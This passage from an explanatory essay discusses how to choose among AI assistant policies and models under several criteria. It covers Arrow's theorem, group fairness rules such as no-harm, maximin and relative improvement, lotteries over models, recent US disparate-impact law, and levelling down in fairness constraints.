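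Ranking the models by their average place avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which others are included. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2. Llama 2 was less accurate than both, but its speed was between theirs. Claude 3 Opus therefore dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place, which moved GPT-3.5 ahead overall. Such reversals were possible in 44 of the 57 subjects.

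Arrow's theorem explains why a better voting rule won't remove every problem of this kind. Applied to criteria, it states that with at least three policies and two criteria, no procedure can meet all these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings by the criteria.
- It produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If every criterion ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking.
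- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

Majority voting violates transitivity, ranking by average place violates the fourth condition, and the strict Pareto rule violates completeness. Under strict priority for safety, the safety ranking always prevails. The theorem does not apply to weighted sums and floors because they use more than rankings, so a change in the size of a lead can alter the choice even if every ranking stays the same.

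Gordienko and colleagues propose giving up the first condition, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. They show that majority voting gives a well-behaved ranking if the combination meets one of three restrictions: single-peakedness, group separability or distance-restrictedness. Rankings are *single-peaked* if one can arrange the models in a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they lie to either side of its top-ranked model. They are *group-separable* if one can split every set of models into two groups so that each metric ranks all of one group above all of the other, though the higher group may differ between metrics.

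The researchers tested these restrictions on 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them, or 41%. A benchmark's operators can therefore check whether majority voting is safe from cycles before they use it.

But a ranking without cycles can still be a bad one. The rankings of the agency's four policies are single-peaked in the order D, B, F, C if one breaks the ties on privacy in that order. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, with the assistant that refuses almost everything at the top.

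### Deliberating or picking

If the agency's admissible weights leave B and C undecided, it can toss a coin or keep deliberating until it prefers one. Wang lists three options for an AI agent facing such a choice: refer it to a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. He regards random picking as quick, easy and perhaps fairer, and as entirely appropriate for choosing between two holidays. He thinks it is often unsuitable for serious choices, partly because it breaks the link between the chooser's reasons and the result, which makes the chooser less accountable.

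The agency's staff would remain accountable for deciding to toss a coin, and they would have to show that neither policy was better. But they couldn't give a claimant a reason for choosing B over C. Deliberation can supply a reason. For example, the staff might conclude that most claimants have nowhere else to check an answer, and that safety should therefore have at least 65% of the combined weight of safety and usefulness. That weighting selects B. It also guides later choices, whereas a series of coin tosses could take the agency from B to C and then to A, which B dominates.

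A sceptic could object that if 60% was also admissible, the staff have only made an arbitrary choice sound respectable. This objection is somewhat persuasive if they settle on the figure and then forget it, but less so if they publish it and keep to it even when it leads to a policy they like less.

Deliberation also takes time, which may not be worthwhile for a small or reversible choice. If the agency is only running a trial, it could randomly assign B to some offices and C to others. Random assignment is also the best way to compare how the two assistants perform, and the results may give the staff a reason to prefer one.

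## When a protected group ends up worse off

The agency's usefulness scores are averages over all the assistant's users. Suppose 20% of users belong to a *protected group*, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or disability, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. The averages for the original five policies break down as follows.

| Policy | Safety | Privacy | Usefulness, all users | Usefulness, majority (80%) | Usefulness, minority (20%) |
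|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 92 | 70 | 65 | 67 | 57 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| D | 99 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 78 | 65 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

B dominated A when usefulness was a single average. But B is 3 points less useful than A to the minority, so neither policy dominates the other once each group has its own usefulness score. C no longer dominates E either, because it is 7 points less useful to the minority. Those were the only two cases of dominance among the five policies, so all five are now non-dominated.

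The average doesn't show the minority's loss because the majority is four times as large. A gain of one point for each majority user offsets a loss of up to four points for each minority user. If the minority made up 2% of users, the same gain would offset a loss of up to 49 points each. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) object that choosing policies by total welfare gives a minority little weight just because it is small.

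An average can also fall when both groups gain, if the mix of users changes. Suppose an assistant scores 80 for the majority and 50 for the minority, who make up 20% of users, for an average of 74. An improved version scores 82 and 55 and attracts more minority users, raising their share to 40%. The average drops to 71.2. The agency should therefore compare policies group by group even when it has no reason to suspect a loss.

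### A test too small to show the loss

If the agency's 500 test items per policy match its mix of users, 400 come from the majority and 100 from the minority. The standard error formula for a gap then gives these results for B compared with A.

| Group | B's lead in usefulness | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 7 | 3.4 | 0.3 to 13.7 |
| Minority | −3 | 7.0 | −16.7 to 10.7 |

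The majority's gain is statistically significant but the minority's loss is not, so an agency that reports only significant differences would conclude that B helps the majority and makes no difference to anyone else. Even if the minority's true loss is 3 points, B would score higher than A for the minority in about a third of tests this size.

The agency would need about 2,070 minority cases per policy for a 3-point gap to be statistically significant. If it kept sampling in proportion to its users, it would need more than 10,000 items to get that many. It could test fewer items by oversampling minority cases and running both policies on the same ones.

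### Smaller groups and single people

Dividing users by one trait at a time can hide a loss too. Here are invented usefulness scores for four groups of equal size.

| Group | Present policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 50 |
| Black men | 60 | 74 |
| White women | 60 | 74 |
| White men | 60 | 54 |

The new policy averages 62 for Black users, 64 for white users, 62 for women and 64 for men. All four averages are higher than before, but Black women lose 10 points and white men lose 6.

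Scoring every combination of traits leaves few test items for each group. Two sexes, five racial categories, three age bands and disability status make 60 groups, with about eight of the 500 test items each. Even if two policies were equally good for all 60, one or two groups would still show a significant loss by chance, on average. As with criteria, the agency should choose the groups before it sees the scores, so that nobody can keep dividing users until a losing group turns up.

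A group's score is an average over its members. If usefulness is the percentage of enquiries resolved, a fall from 60 to 57 might mean that three people in a hundred no longer get their enquiry resolved, or that thirty no longer do and twenty-seven others now do.

Some members of a protected group can be harmed even when the group gains on average. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) includes a scenario in which the effect of being selected for a benefit, such as a mortgage, is spread evenly from −0.5 to 1 across the protected group. The effect can be negative because a borrower who can't repay may be evicted. If the lender approves the whole group, the average member gains 0.25, but a third of the members are worse off than if the lender had turned them down. Approving only those who benefit would raise the average gain across the whole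 group to 0.33.

A large public service can hardly change anything without making somebody worse off, so giving each person a separate coordinate would rule out almost every change. In practice the agency has to compare groups, which protects their members only on average.

### The no-harm condition

Under a *no-harm condition*, a policy is eligible only if it leaves no group worse off than under a *baseline*, often the current policy. The following policies are eligible on usefulness alone.

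| Baseline | Eligible policies |
|---|---|
| A | A, C, E |
| B | B, C, E |
| C | C |
| D | all five |
| E | E |

Like dominance, the condition doesn't require deciding how much one group's gain counts against another's loss. It also protects groups too small to affect an average or win a vote. When the agency replaces A with B, minority users get a worse service so that others can have a better one, without being asked whether they accept this.

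But the majority can also use the condition to block the correction of an advantage it has had for years. Suppose the agency's offices now serve the majority at a level of 80 and the minority at 40, because they have always put their best staff in majority districts. A new assistant would score 76 for the majority and 74 for the minority. The condition rules the assistant out because the majority would lose 4 points, even though the minority would gain 34.

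Defenders of the condition can reply that the agency has picked the wrong baseline. If both groups were entitled to an equal share of the present service, the baseline would be 72 for each, and the new assistant would leave both better off. This seems the right way to apply the condition to an unjust starting point, but the result now depends on a judgement about what each group was entitled to, which the Pareto rule cannot supply.

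The agency could instead apply the condition only to the group that has been worse off. That removes the majority's veto, but it protects some people and not others according to a trait such as race, which may itself be unlawful.

If the agency updates the baseline after every change, an early choice can also become permanent. Starting from A, it may move to C or to E. It then can't switch to the other, because the majority would lose 8 points going from C to E and the minority would lose 7 going from E to C. Keeping A as the baseline leaves both options open.

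The condition is easiest to defend for routine changes, such as a software update, when nobody has a serious complaint about the present service. If people do have such a complaint, using the present service as the baseline assumes that the complaint is unfounded.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists have long wanted to approve some changes that leave somebody worse off. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. John Hicks's version counts a change as an improvement if the losers couldn't afford to pay the winners to give it up.

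Replacing A with B passes both tests. Suppose there are 1,000 users and each values a point of usefulness at $1. The 800 majority users gain $5,600 in total, and the 200 minority users lose $600. The majority could cover that loss by paying 75 cents each out of their $7 gains. The minority would pay at most $600 to keep A, but the majority would want at least $5,600 to stay with it.

If the winners do pay, everyone ends up better off, and B plus the payments dominates A when each person is a coordinate. But neither test requires any payment. Without it, the minority is 3 points worse off, and that loss isn't justified by the fact that other people could have made up for it but chose not to.

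The usual defence of choosing by total gain is that a government makes many decisions, so those who lose from one will gain from another. This is plausible when the losers vary, but a small group whose needs differ from everyone else's may lose repeatedly because each decision gives it the same small weight. Another defence is that the tax system can deal with distribution separately. However, an agency choosing an AI assistant has no power to tax the winners, and those who have that power may not use it.

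Measuring gains and losses in money also makes poorer people's losses look smaller, because they can't offer as much to avoid them. And because a change alters who has what, it can alter what people would pay. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that Kaldor's test can approve a change and then, after it has happened, approve reversing it.

The agency can avoid these problems by compensating minority users in kind. If caseworkers give them enough extra help to bring their usefulness score back to 60, B with that help scores at least as well as A for both groups and better on safety. B with the help therefore dominates A, unless the agency also counts the cost of the caseworkers.

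### The least unfair policy in the Pareto set

With A as the baseline, the no-harm condition leaves both C and E eligible, so the agency needs some further rule to choose between them. Viviano and Bradic propose one for social programmes that decide whom to treat:

1. List the policies that the law and the budget allow, and estimate each group's welfare under each.
2. Keep the policies that are non-dominated with groups as coordinates.
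3. Choose the least unfair of these, using whatever measure of unfairness the policymaker adopts.

On the agency's usefulness scores, only C and E remain after step 2, since each is better for both groups than A, B and D. If unfairness is the gap between the groups' scores, it is 15 points for C and 0 for E, so the rule selects E. Without step 2, A and D would have tied with E, because their gaps are also 0.

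Viviano and Bradic give a similar example, in which the groups benefit equally if the programme treats nobody. Their rule excludes that option because it leaves places unused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disadvantaged group is 20% of the population, treatment gives each of its members 20 points and everyone else 10, and the programme has places for 36% of people. Treating 20% of the disadvantaged group and 40% of the rest fills every place and gives each group an average gain of 4 points, so the gap is zero.

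The result in this example also depends on how unfairness is measured. If the programme treated the whole disadvantaged group and gave the remaining places to others, the disadvantaged group would gain 20 points on average and the rest 2. Total welfare would also be higher, at 5.6 points per person instead of 4. The rule rejects this option because the gap in gains is 18 points, even though it favours the people who started out worse off. A policymaker who wants to help them should measure the gap in how well off people end up, not the gap in gains.

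The paper proposing the rule describes it with the medical maxim "first do no harm", but the rule doesn't measure harm against a baseline. If the agency already used C, the rule would still select E, and the majority would lose 8 points. The rule guarantees only that the chosen policy is non-dominated.

Step 2 also rules out fewer policies as coordinates are added. When safety and privacy count as well, all five policies remain, and A, D and E tie as the least unfair. The agency could then end up with D, which treats everyone equally by refusing nearly every request.

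Viviano and Bradic state the underlying preference for pairs of policies, choosing the dominating policy if there is one and the fairer policy otherwise. They assume that this preference is transitive, but it need not be. Suppose three policies score (90, 70), (60, 60) and (55, 71) for the two groups. The first is preferred to the second because it dominates it. The second is preferred to the third because neither dominates the other and the second has the smaller gap, 0 against 16. The third is preferred to the first for the same reason, with a gap of 16 against 20. Each policy therefore loses to another. The agency can avoid this cycle by removing all dominated policies from the list, as in the steps above, before comparing gaps.

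### The best outcome for the worst-off group

*Minimax Pareto fairness*, a rule proposed by Martinez and colleagues, is based on each group's level of error, not the gap between groups. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) describe it in *Maximin Relative Improvement* as choosing the classifier on the Pareto front whose worst group error is smallest. The agency can apply it by taking the lower of each policy's two usefulness scores and choosing the policy for which that score is highest. The lower scores are 60 for A, 57 for B, 73 for C, 5 for D and 80 for E, so this rule also selects E.

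The Pareto requirement settles ties such as (80, 60) against (60, 60), where the lowest scores are equal. Another way to settle them, called *leximin*, is to compare the next worst-off groups whenever the worst-off groups tie.

Much of the rule's appeal comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arranging institutions to benefit the worst off. Its drawback is that other people's gains count only when the worst off do equally well under both policies. The rule ranks (61, 61) above (95, 60), regardless of group size.

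There are intermediate positions. The *alpha fairness* formula that Chen, Hooker and Leben examine adds up

u^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

over everybody, where u is a person's welfare and α, at least 0 and not equal to 1, sets how much the formula favours the badly off. At α = 0 it is plain total welfare, and as α grows it approaches the worst-off rule. If the usefulness scores in the group table measure welfare, B beats A until α reaches about 32. For comparison, α = 1, where the formula uses logarithms instead, amounts to multiplying everyone's welfare together. So rejecting B because of the minority's 3-point loss takes either something very close to absolute priority for the worst off or a separate principle, such as the no-harm condition.

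The rule also assumes that scores mean the same thing for both groups. If the minority's questions concern a benefit with unclear regulations, perhaps no assistant can score above 50 on them. The agency would then accept any loss in the assistant's usefulness to the majority in exchange for a fraction of a point on questions that nobody can answer well.

### Equal shares of the possible improvement

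Han and colleagues respond to this problem by measuring each group's gain against what that group could have gained. Their paper uses prediction errors, for which lower is better. In terms of scores, the *relative improvement* of group g under policy x is

(score of x for g − baseline score for g) / (best available score for g − baseline score for g).

The rule is to choose the policy whose smallest relative improvement is largest. With A as the baseline, the best available scores are 88 for the majority (under C) and 80 for the minority (under E).

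| Policy | Majority | Minority | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 25% | −15% | −15% |
| C | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| D | −196% | −275% | −275% |
| E | 71% | 100% | 71% |

E wins again, but only because of the baseline. If the agency started from D, where both groups score 5, C's smaller figure would be 90.7% and E's 90.4%, so C would win.

Han and colleagues prove that their rule never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, provided that the baseline is one of the available options. The baseline has a relative improvement of zero for every group, so the chosen policy's smallest relative improvement can't be below zero. If the old system is no longer available, the guarantee doesn't apply. The ratio is also undefined when some group already has its best available score. With E as the baseline, for example, the minority has nothing to gain and the formula divides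 by zero.

A rival rule, *minimax regret*, lacks the guarantee. A group's regret is the gap between its score and the best score it could have had, and the rule minimises the largest regret. Han and colleagues illustrate the problem using 2018 census survey data and a model that predicts North Dakota workers' incomes from their ages. The baseline guesses the same average income for everyone. Using age can reduce the error roughly ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

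Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible reduction and white workers −74% of theirs, so white workers had worse predictions than if the model had ignored age. If the possible reductions are 10 units for non-white workers and 1 unit for white workers, the regrets are nearly equal, at 1.8 and 1.74 units. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57% of their possible reductions.

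Here the guarantee protected the majority but reduced the minority's gain. In the same rough units, non-white workers went from a gain of 8.2 to a gain of 5.7, while white workers went from a loss of 0.74 to a gain of 0.57. Anyone who thinks a unit of error matters equally whoever bears it could reasonably prefer the first result. Relative improvement is more attractive when there is no common unit, because multiplying one group's scores by a constant doesn't change the choice.

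North Dakota is an extreme case, but some imbalance is common. Han and colleagues fitted 400 such models, one for each combination of fifty states, two ways of dividing workers and four predictors. In 26% of the models, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. These were simple models with one predictor each, so the figures don't show how often this happens with a language model.

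For two groups, the rule is the same as the solution to two-person bargaining that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the result is non-dominated, it doesn't depend on the groups' names, rescaling the scores doesn't change it, and a wider choice of models never hurts a group as long as the other group's best score stays the same. With more than two groups, no rule meets all four, and choosing by the smallest relative improvement alone can select a dominated policy, so Han and colleagues apply leximin to the percentages. They present the conditions as a guide to choosing a rule and don't claim that their rule is always best.

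### Lotteries over models

So far the agency has had to give every user the same assistant. If it can use several, it may be able to do better for the worst-served group than any single assistant could. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this using people's votes between two models' answers. A *lottery* assigns each model a probability. A *maximal lottery* is one that no single model or other lottery beats more than half the time.

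In the paper's example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Each preference holds in 80% of the group's votes on that pair. If English speakers cast 80% of all votes, model 1 beats both rivals overall, so the maximal lottery selects it with probability 1, even though 80% of Spanish speakers' votes favor model 3 over it.

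A *robust lottery* maximises the worst win rate that any group could face against any rival. In this example, it uses model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 the rest, and its worst win rate is 40% in each group. Model 1 alone has a worst win rate of 50% among English speakers, against a copy of itself, and 20% among Spanish speakers. The robust lottery doesn't dominate model 1, because English speakers' worst win rate is lower under the lottery.

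Khalaf and colleagues found the same pattern in votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing models, grouped by prompt language. The maximal lottery consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, while the robust lottery mixed it with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries improved the win rate of the worst-served group and modestly reduced that of the best-served groups. Results were similar for the HUMAINE collection, grouped by ethnicity. Newer models have since replaced all four models, so the method matters more than this particular mix.

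Treating the groups separately would often be better. In the illustration, English speakers could always get model 1, while Spanish speakers got each of the three models a third of the time. Both groups would then be guaranteed 50%, which dominates the robust lottery's 40%. Choosing a model by the language of a question is probably uncontroversial, but choosing one by the user's race would not be, and Viviano and Bradic note that separate policies for different groups can violate discrimination law. Using the same lottery for everybody avoids this problem.

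### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

American employment law contains a test that resembles a search for a dominating policy. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, an employer can be liable for a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A case has traditionally had three steps, which Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, sets out:

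1. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the policy served a legitimate business purpose.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Consider three programs for screening job applicants, again with invented scores.

| Screen | How well it predicts job performance | Minority selection rate as a share of the majority's |
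|---|---|---|
| X (in use) | 70 | 60% |
| Y | 70 | 80% |
| Z | 69 | 95% |

Y dominates X on these two criteria, so a plaintiff who can point to Y has a strong case at the third step. Z conflicts with X, and whether it counts as an alternative depends on how closely it must match the employer's own screen. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the narrow view. It would require plaintiffs to identify an alternative that is equally effective and has less disparate impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Under this requirement, which is close to the strict Pareto rule, Z would fail by one point, although it removes most of the disparity.

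The resemblance holds only when the screens are compared on these two criteria. If the employer has a fixed number of jobs, moving from X to Y gives some of them to minority applicants whom X would have rejected, and majority applicants lose the same number. Neither screen dominates the other when they are compared by how each group fares, so the legal test can favour a change that leaves one group worse off. It can also favour an alternative that narrows a disparity without helping anybody (see the next section).

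Machine learning should make alternatives easier to find, because a developer can train many versions of a screen and compare them. A plaintiff without access to the model and the applicants' records can't easily do the same.

Federal enforcement of the doctrine has largely stopped since April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give it low priority. Hunton's *Disparate Impact in Name Only* (2026) lists what followed. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, told its investigators to close all pending disparate impact charges. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The June 2026 opinion called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they impose liability for effects alone. In July the Education Department withdrew its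 own rules.

The retreat continued on 16 October 2026, when the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw its guidance on how employers should identify adverse impact and validate their tests. It planned for the rule to take effect in January 2027. On 28 October, its commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind separate guidance on criminal record checks, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

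Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into employment law in 1991. That statute remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't have the force of law. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

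The law differs in other fields. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from its lending rules, effective 21 July 2026. National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Theories* describes a pending court challenge to that change.

An employer that doesn't compare its screening results by group may lose a private lawsuit, but the Justice Department objects that the old guidelines push employers into decisions based on race. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the department's memo has complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

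Agencies and plaintiffs can still use outcome data as evidence of intentional discrimination. But the EEOC has separate proposals to end its requirements to keep and report such data. National Law Review's article on the October rule warns that together they could remove the main federal mandate to collect applicants' demographic data, although some state and local requirements would remain. An employer that stops collecting the data can't fill in a group table, and a plaintiff will find it harder to show that a better screen exists.

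## Equality reached by making people worse off

An agency can close a gap between two groups by improving service to the worse-off group or worsening service to the better-off group. *Levelling down* means worsening service to the better-off group without benefiting the worse-off group.

Suppose B is more useful to the majority because it can fill in forms in the main official language. The vendor can't yet offer this in the minority's language, so it proposes to switch the feature off for everybody. The resulting policy, G (not the G that cut corners in a surge), is as safe and private as B.

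| Policy | Usefulness, majority (80%) | Usefulness, minority (20%) | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 67 | 57 | 65 | 10 |
| G | 57 | 57 | 57 | 0 |

Whether B dominates G depends on which of these figures the agency uses as criteria, with a smaller gap coded as better.

| Criteria for usefulness | Result |
|---|---|
| Each group's score | B dominates G |
| Each group's score and the gap | conflict |
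| The average and the gap | conflict |
| The gap alone | G dominates B |

If the groups' scores are the only criteria, G is a waste, because the majority loses 10 points and nobody gains. But if the gap between the groups is also a criterion, that loss is traded against a smaller gap, and the strict Pareto rule does not settle the choice.

A policy that levels down can still be dominated when the gap is counted as a criterion. For example, a policy with B's safety and privacy and a usefulness of 80 for both groups would dominate G, since it would have the same gap and higher scores.

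Used alone, the gap between groups is the most dangerous measure because it can shrink when one group is made worse off and no one gains. A ratio of selection rates has the same fault. Suppose a hiring screen passes 50% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants, for a ratio of 60%. The employer could raise the ratio to 80% by passing only 37.5% of majority applicants and leaving the extra jobs empty, which would help no minority applicant.

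An agency can give the gap some weight without ever preferring G. Suppose it values usefulness at the average minus λ times the gap. Taking a point from the majority lowers the average by 0.8 and the gap by 1, so levelling down pays only if λ is above 0.8. With λ = 0.6, A scores 60, B scores 59 and G scores 57. The agency then cares enough about inequality to rank A's usefulness above B's, but it still ranks B above G. (If the minority were the better-off group, the limit would be 0.2.)

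### The levelling-down objection

Including the gap as a separate criterion makes sense only if equality has some value apart from its effects on people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* that if inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be in one way a change for the better, however it comes about. On this view, it would be in one way better if a disaster reduced the better off to everyone else's level, or if somebody blinded all the sighted people in a society without helping the blind.

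Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Egalitarians can answer that they don't recommend blinding anybody, because they care about welfare as well as equality. The agency with λ = 0.6 likewise prefers B to G. But the objection is that G is not better than B in any respect, whereas this agency takes 6 points off B for its gap.

The American philosopher Larry Temkin, author of *Inequality* (1993), accepts that levelling down makes things better in one respect. He thinks the objection to levelling down relies on the false assumption that an outcome can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. Suppose the wicked flourish more than the saints after death. Many people would find this unjust, even if bringing the wicked down would benefit nobody. Or suppose a reckless policy leaves future people with poor lives, while a cautious policy would have led to different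 people being born. The reckless outcome seems worse, though it isn't worse for anyone who lives in it.

These examples give reason to doubt the assumption, but they don't show that equality is valuable in itself. Someone can believe that the wicked deserve less than the saints and still see nothing good in G, because the agency's majority users have done nothing to deserve worse service.

Parfit suggested an alternative that avoids the objection, the *priority view*, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. This view can be expressed by adding up g(u) over everybody, where u is a person's welfare and g is a function that rises ever more slowly as welfare increases. The alpha fairness formula, for α above zero, is one example. If usefulness measures welfare and g is the square root, the total for ten users is 80.6 under B and 75.5 under G. No such g can rank G higher,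 because B gives every user at least as much.

Parfit compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe because of the altitude and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Likewise, on the priority view, the minority's 57 points count the same whether the majority has 57 or 97. The agency can still count the insult of receiving a worse service from a public body as a loss of welfare, because feeling insulted is an effect on people. Counting it doesn't require assuming that equality is valuable in itself.

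Apparent levelling down sometimes helps the worse-off group. Suppose usefulness is the percentage of applicants who complete a grant application correctly. There are 800 majority and 200 minority applicants, and the agency awards 500 grants by lottery among the correct applications. Under B, 536 majority and 114 minority applicants apply correctly, and the minority can expect about 88 grants. Under G, the minority number is still 114 but the majority number falls to 456, so the minority can expect 100 grants. B dominates G on the groups' usefulness scores, but neither policy dominates on expected grants, because the majority gets more under B and the minority gets more under G.

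### Giving weight to something besides welfare

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, economists at Harvard Law School, published a more general argument in 2001. They proved that any method of assessing policies that gives weight to something besides people's welfare will sometimes prefer a policy that is worse for everyone. The proof is short:

1. If a method gives weight to something else, it must rank some policy P above some policy Q even though everyone has the same welfare under both.
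2. Change P by taking a small amount of something that everyone values, such as money, from each person.
3. If the amount is small enough, the method still ranks the changed P above Q, although everyone is now worse off under it.

Suppose an agency scores each policy by average welfare and adds 2 points if the policy approves the same share of each group's applications. P and Q both give everyone a welfare of 60, but only P has equal approval rates, so P scores 62 and Q scores 60. If everyone's welfare under P falls to 59, P still scores 61, and the agency prefers it to Q even though everyone is worse off under P.

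Step 3 assumes that a tiny loss of welfare can't reverse the ranking. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agency that uses equal approval rates only to break ties between policies that are equally good for everyone, because any loss of welfare would make it switch to Q. The theorem also doesn't cover every concern for equality. If usefulness measures welfare, the gap in usefulness is a fact about welfare, and, as we have seen, a penalty on that gap leads to levelling down only when the penalty is large.

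The usual reply is that the theorem is an objection to fairness only if nothing but welfare matters. People who value fairness in itself think it is worth some loss of welfare. The theorem shows that they must sometimes accept a loss for everyone, but they may see no reason why a loss worth imposing on some people becomes unacceptable when everyone shares it. Defenders of Kaplow and Shavell can ask whom the agency serves by choosing a policy that is worse for every user. That is a good question when the policy's only advantage is a statistic such as equal approval rates, but it has less force when the policy protects a right, as in Sen's liberal paradox.

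### How parity constraints cause levelling down

Developers of prediction systems can level down without intending to. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain how this follows from two ordinary steps. A developer requires some rate to be equal for all groups, then picks the most accurate model that meets the requirement. The requirement leaves open how high the rate should be. Demographic parity, for example, requires the same share of positive decisions in each group, and a lender can satisfy it by approving everyone or nobody.

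Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has lower *recall* for Black patients, meaning it identifies a smaller share of those who will develop the disease. The developer can raise recall for Black patients by changing their least certain "low risk" predictions to "high risk". The first changes reduce accuracy only slightly, because those predictions were barely more likely to be right than wrong. Later changes reduce it more, because those predictions were more certain. At some point, the developer loses less accuracy by closing the rest of the gap another way, which is to change uncertain predictions for white patients from "high risk" to "low risk".

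Suppose recall starts at 80% for white patients and 60% for Black patients, the groups are the same size, and each group loses accuracy in proportion to the square of the change in its recall.

| Recall, white patients | Recall, Black patients | Accuracy lost (relative units) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20² = 400 |
| 70% | 70% | 10² + 10² = 200 |
| 80% | 70% | 10² = 100 |

A developer who insists on equal recall and otherwise maximises accuracy will choose 70% for both groups. Compared with the last row, this system is less accurate and misses ten more of every hundred white patients who will develop cancer, without benefiting Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and others that, for a well-calibrated classifier, moving both groups in this way is the most accurate way to reach parity.

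Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they predicted income from census data and imposed three parity requirements, one at a time. With IBM's AI Fairness 360, they reweighted a set of credit records. Each time, the disadvantaged sex's rate rose and the advantaged sex's rate fell, though these runs don't show how much of the fall was avoidable. The disadvantaged group did gain in these examples, but the paper cites worse results from computer vision. Zietlow and others found that most fairness methods there narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group.

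Standard reports can hide such losses because they give only the gap between two groups' rates. If recall falls from 80% in one group and 60% in the other to 50% in both, the report shows only that a 20-point gap has closed. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers in the field rarely collect the evidence needed to justify levelling down, though they don't rule it out in principle. They object to it most clearly in medicine, where higher recall for one group is valuable regardless of another group's recall.

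### How much accuracy parity can cost

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured the losses on four prediction tasks built from US census surveys, including income and employment. One of the methods he tested aims for *equalized odds*, which requires every group to have the same true-positive and false-positive rates. The method leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold for a positive decision. Because the rates must match, no group can do better than the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

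This adjustment lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Part of the loss occurs because the adjustment maximises *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases, while the original model maximises plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst-off combination.

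The worst-off combination can change when the thresholds do, so Tomar also tracked each combination separately, since these figures don't follow a single group. The hardest-hit combination's loss of balanced accuracy exceeded the general loss by no more than it did when he reran the original model. He concludes that the adjustment levels down rather than shifting harm onto one subgroup. The averages support a broad loss of accuracy but don't show that every group lost in every run. The adjustment also narrowed the equalized-odds gap between combinations by 8.7 points, so neither model Pareto-dominates the other if that gap is a criterion.

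Tomar also found that an audit's headline result can be misleading. Among cases where a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex, he counted how often it had also widened a gap between groups defined by both, or reduced accuracy for the worst-off of these groups.

| Cases | Share with such a regression |
|---|---|
| All threshold adjustments that narrowed a gap | 94.2% |
| Those within 1 point of the original model's accuracy | 61.7% (95% interval 53.5% to 70.1%) |
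| Reruns of the original model | 55.0% |

The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 1.7% of the adjustments behind it kept enough accuracy for an auditor following Tomar's own rule to recommend them. Among those, the rate isn't distinguishable from what a rerun produces by chance. Threshold adjustment is therefore usually a poor choice here because it loses too much accuracy, and the data don't show that the few acceptable adjustments harm subgroups.

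Audits of this kind are unstable in general. When Tomar repeated an audit with complete demographic data and a different random seed, which also changed the sample of records, the recommended method changed in 53.8% of comparisons.

### Meta's housing advertisements

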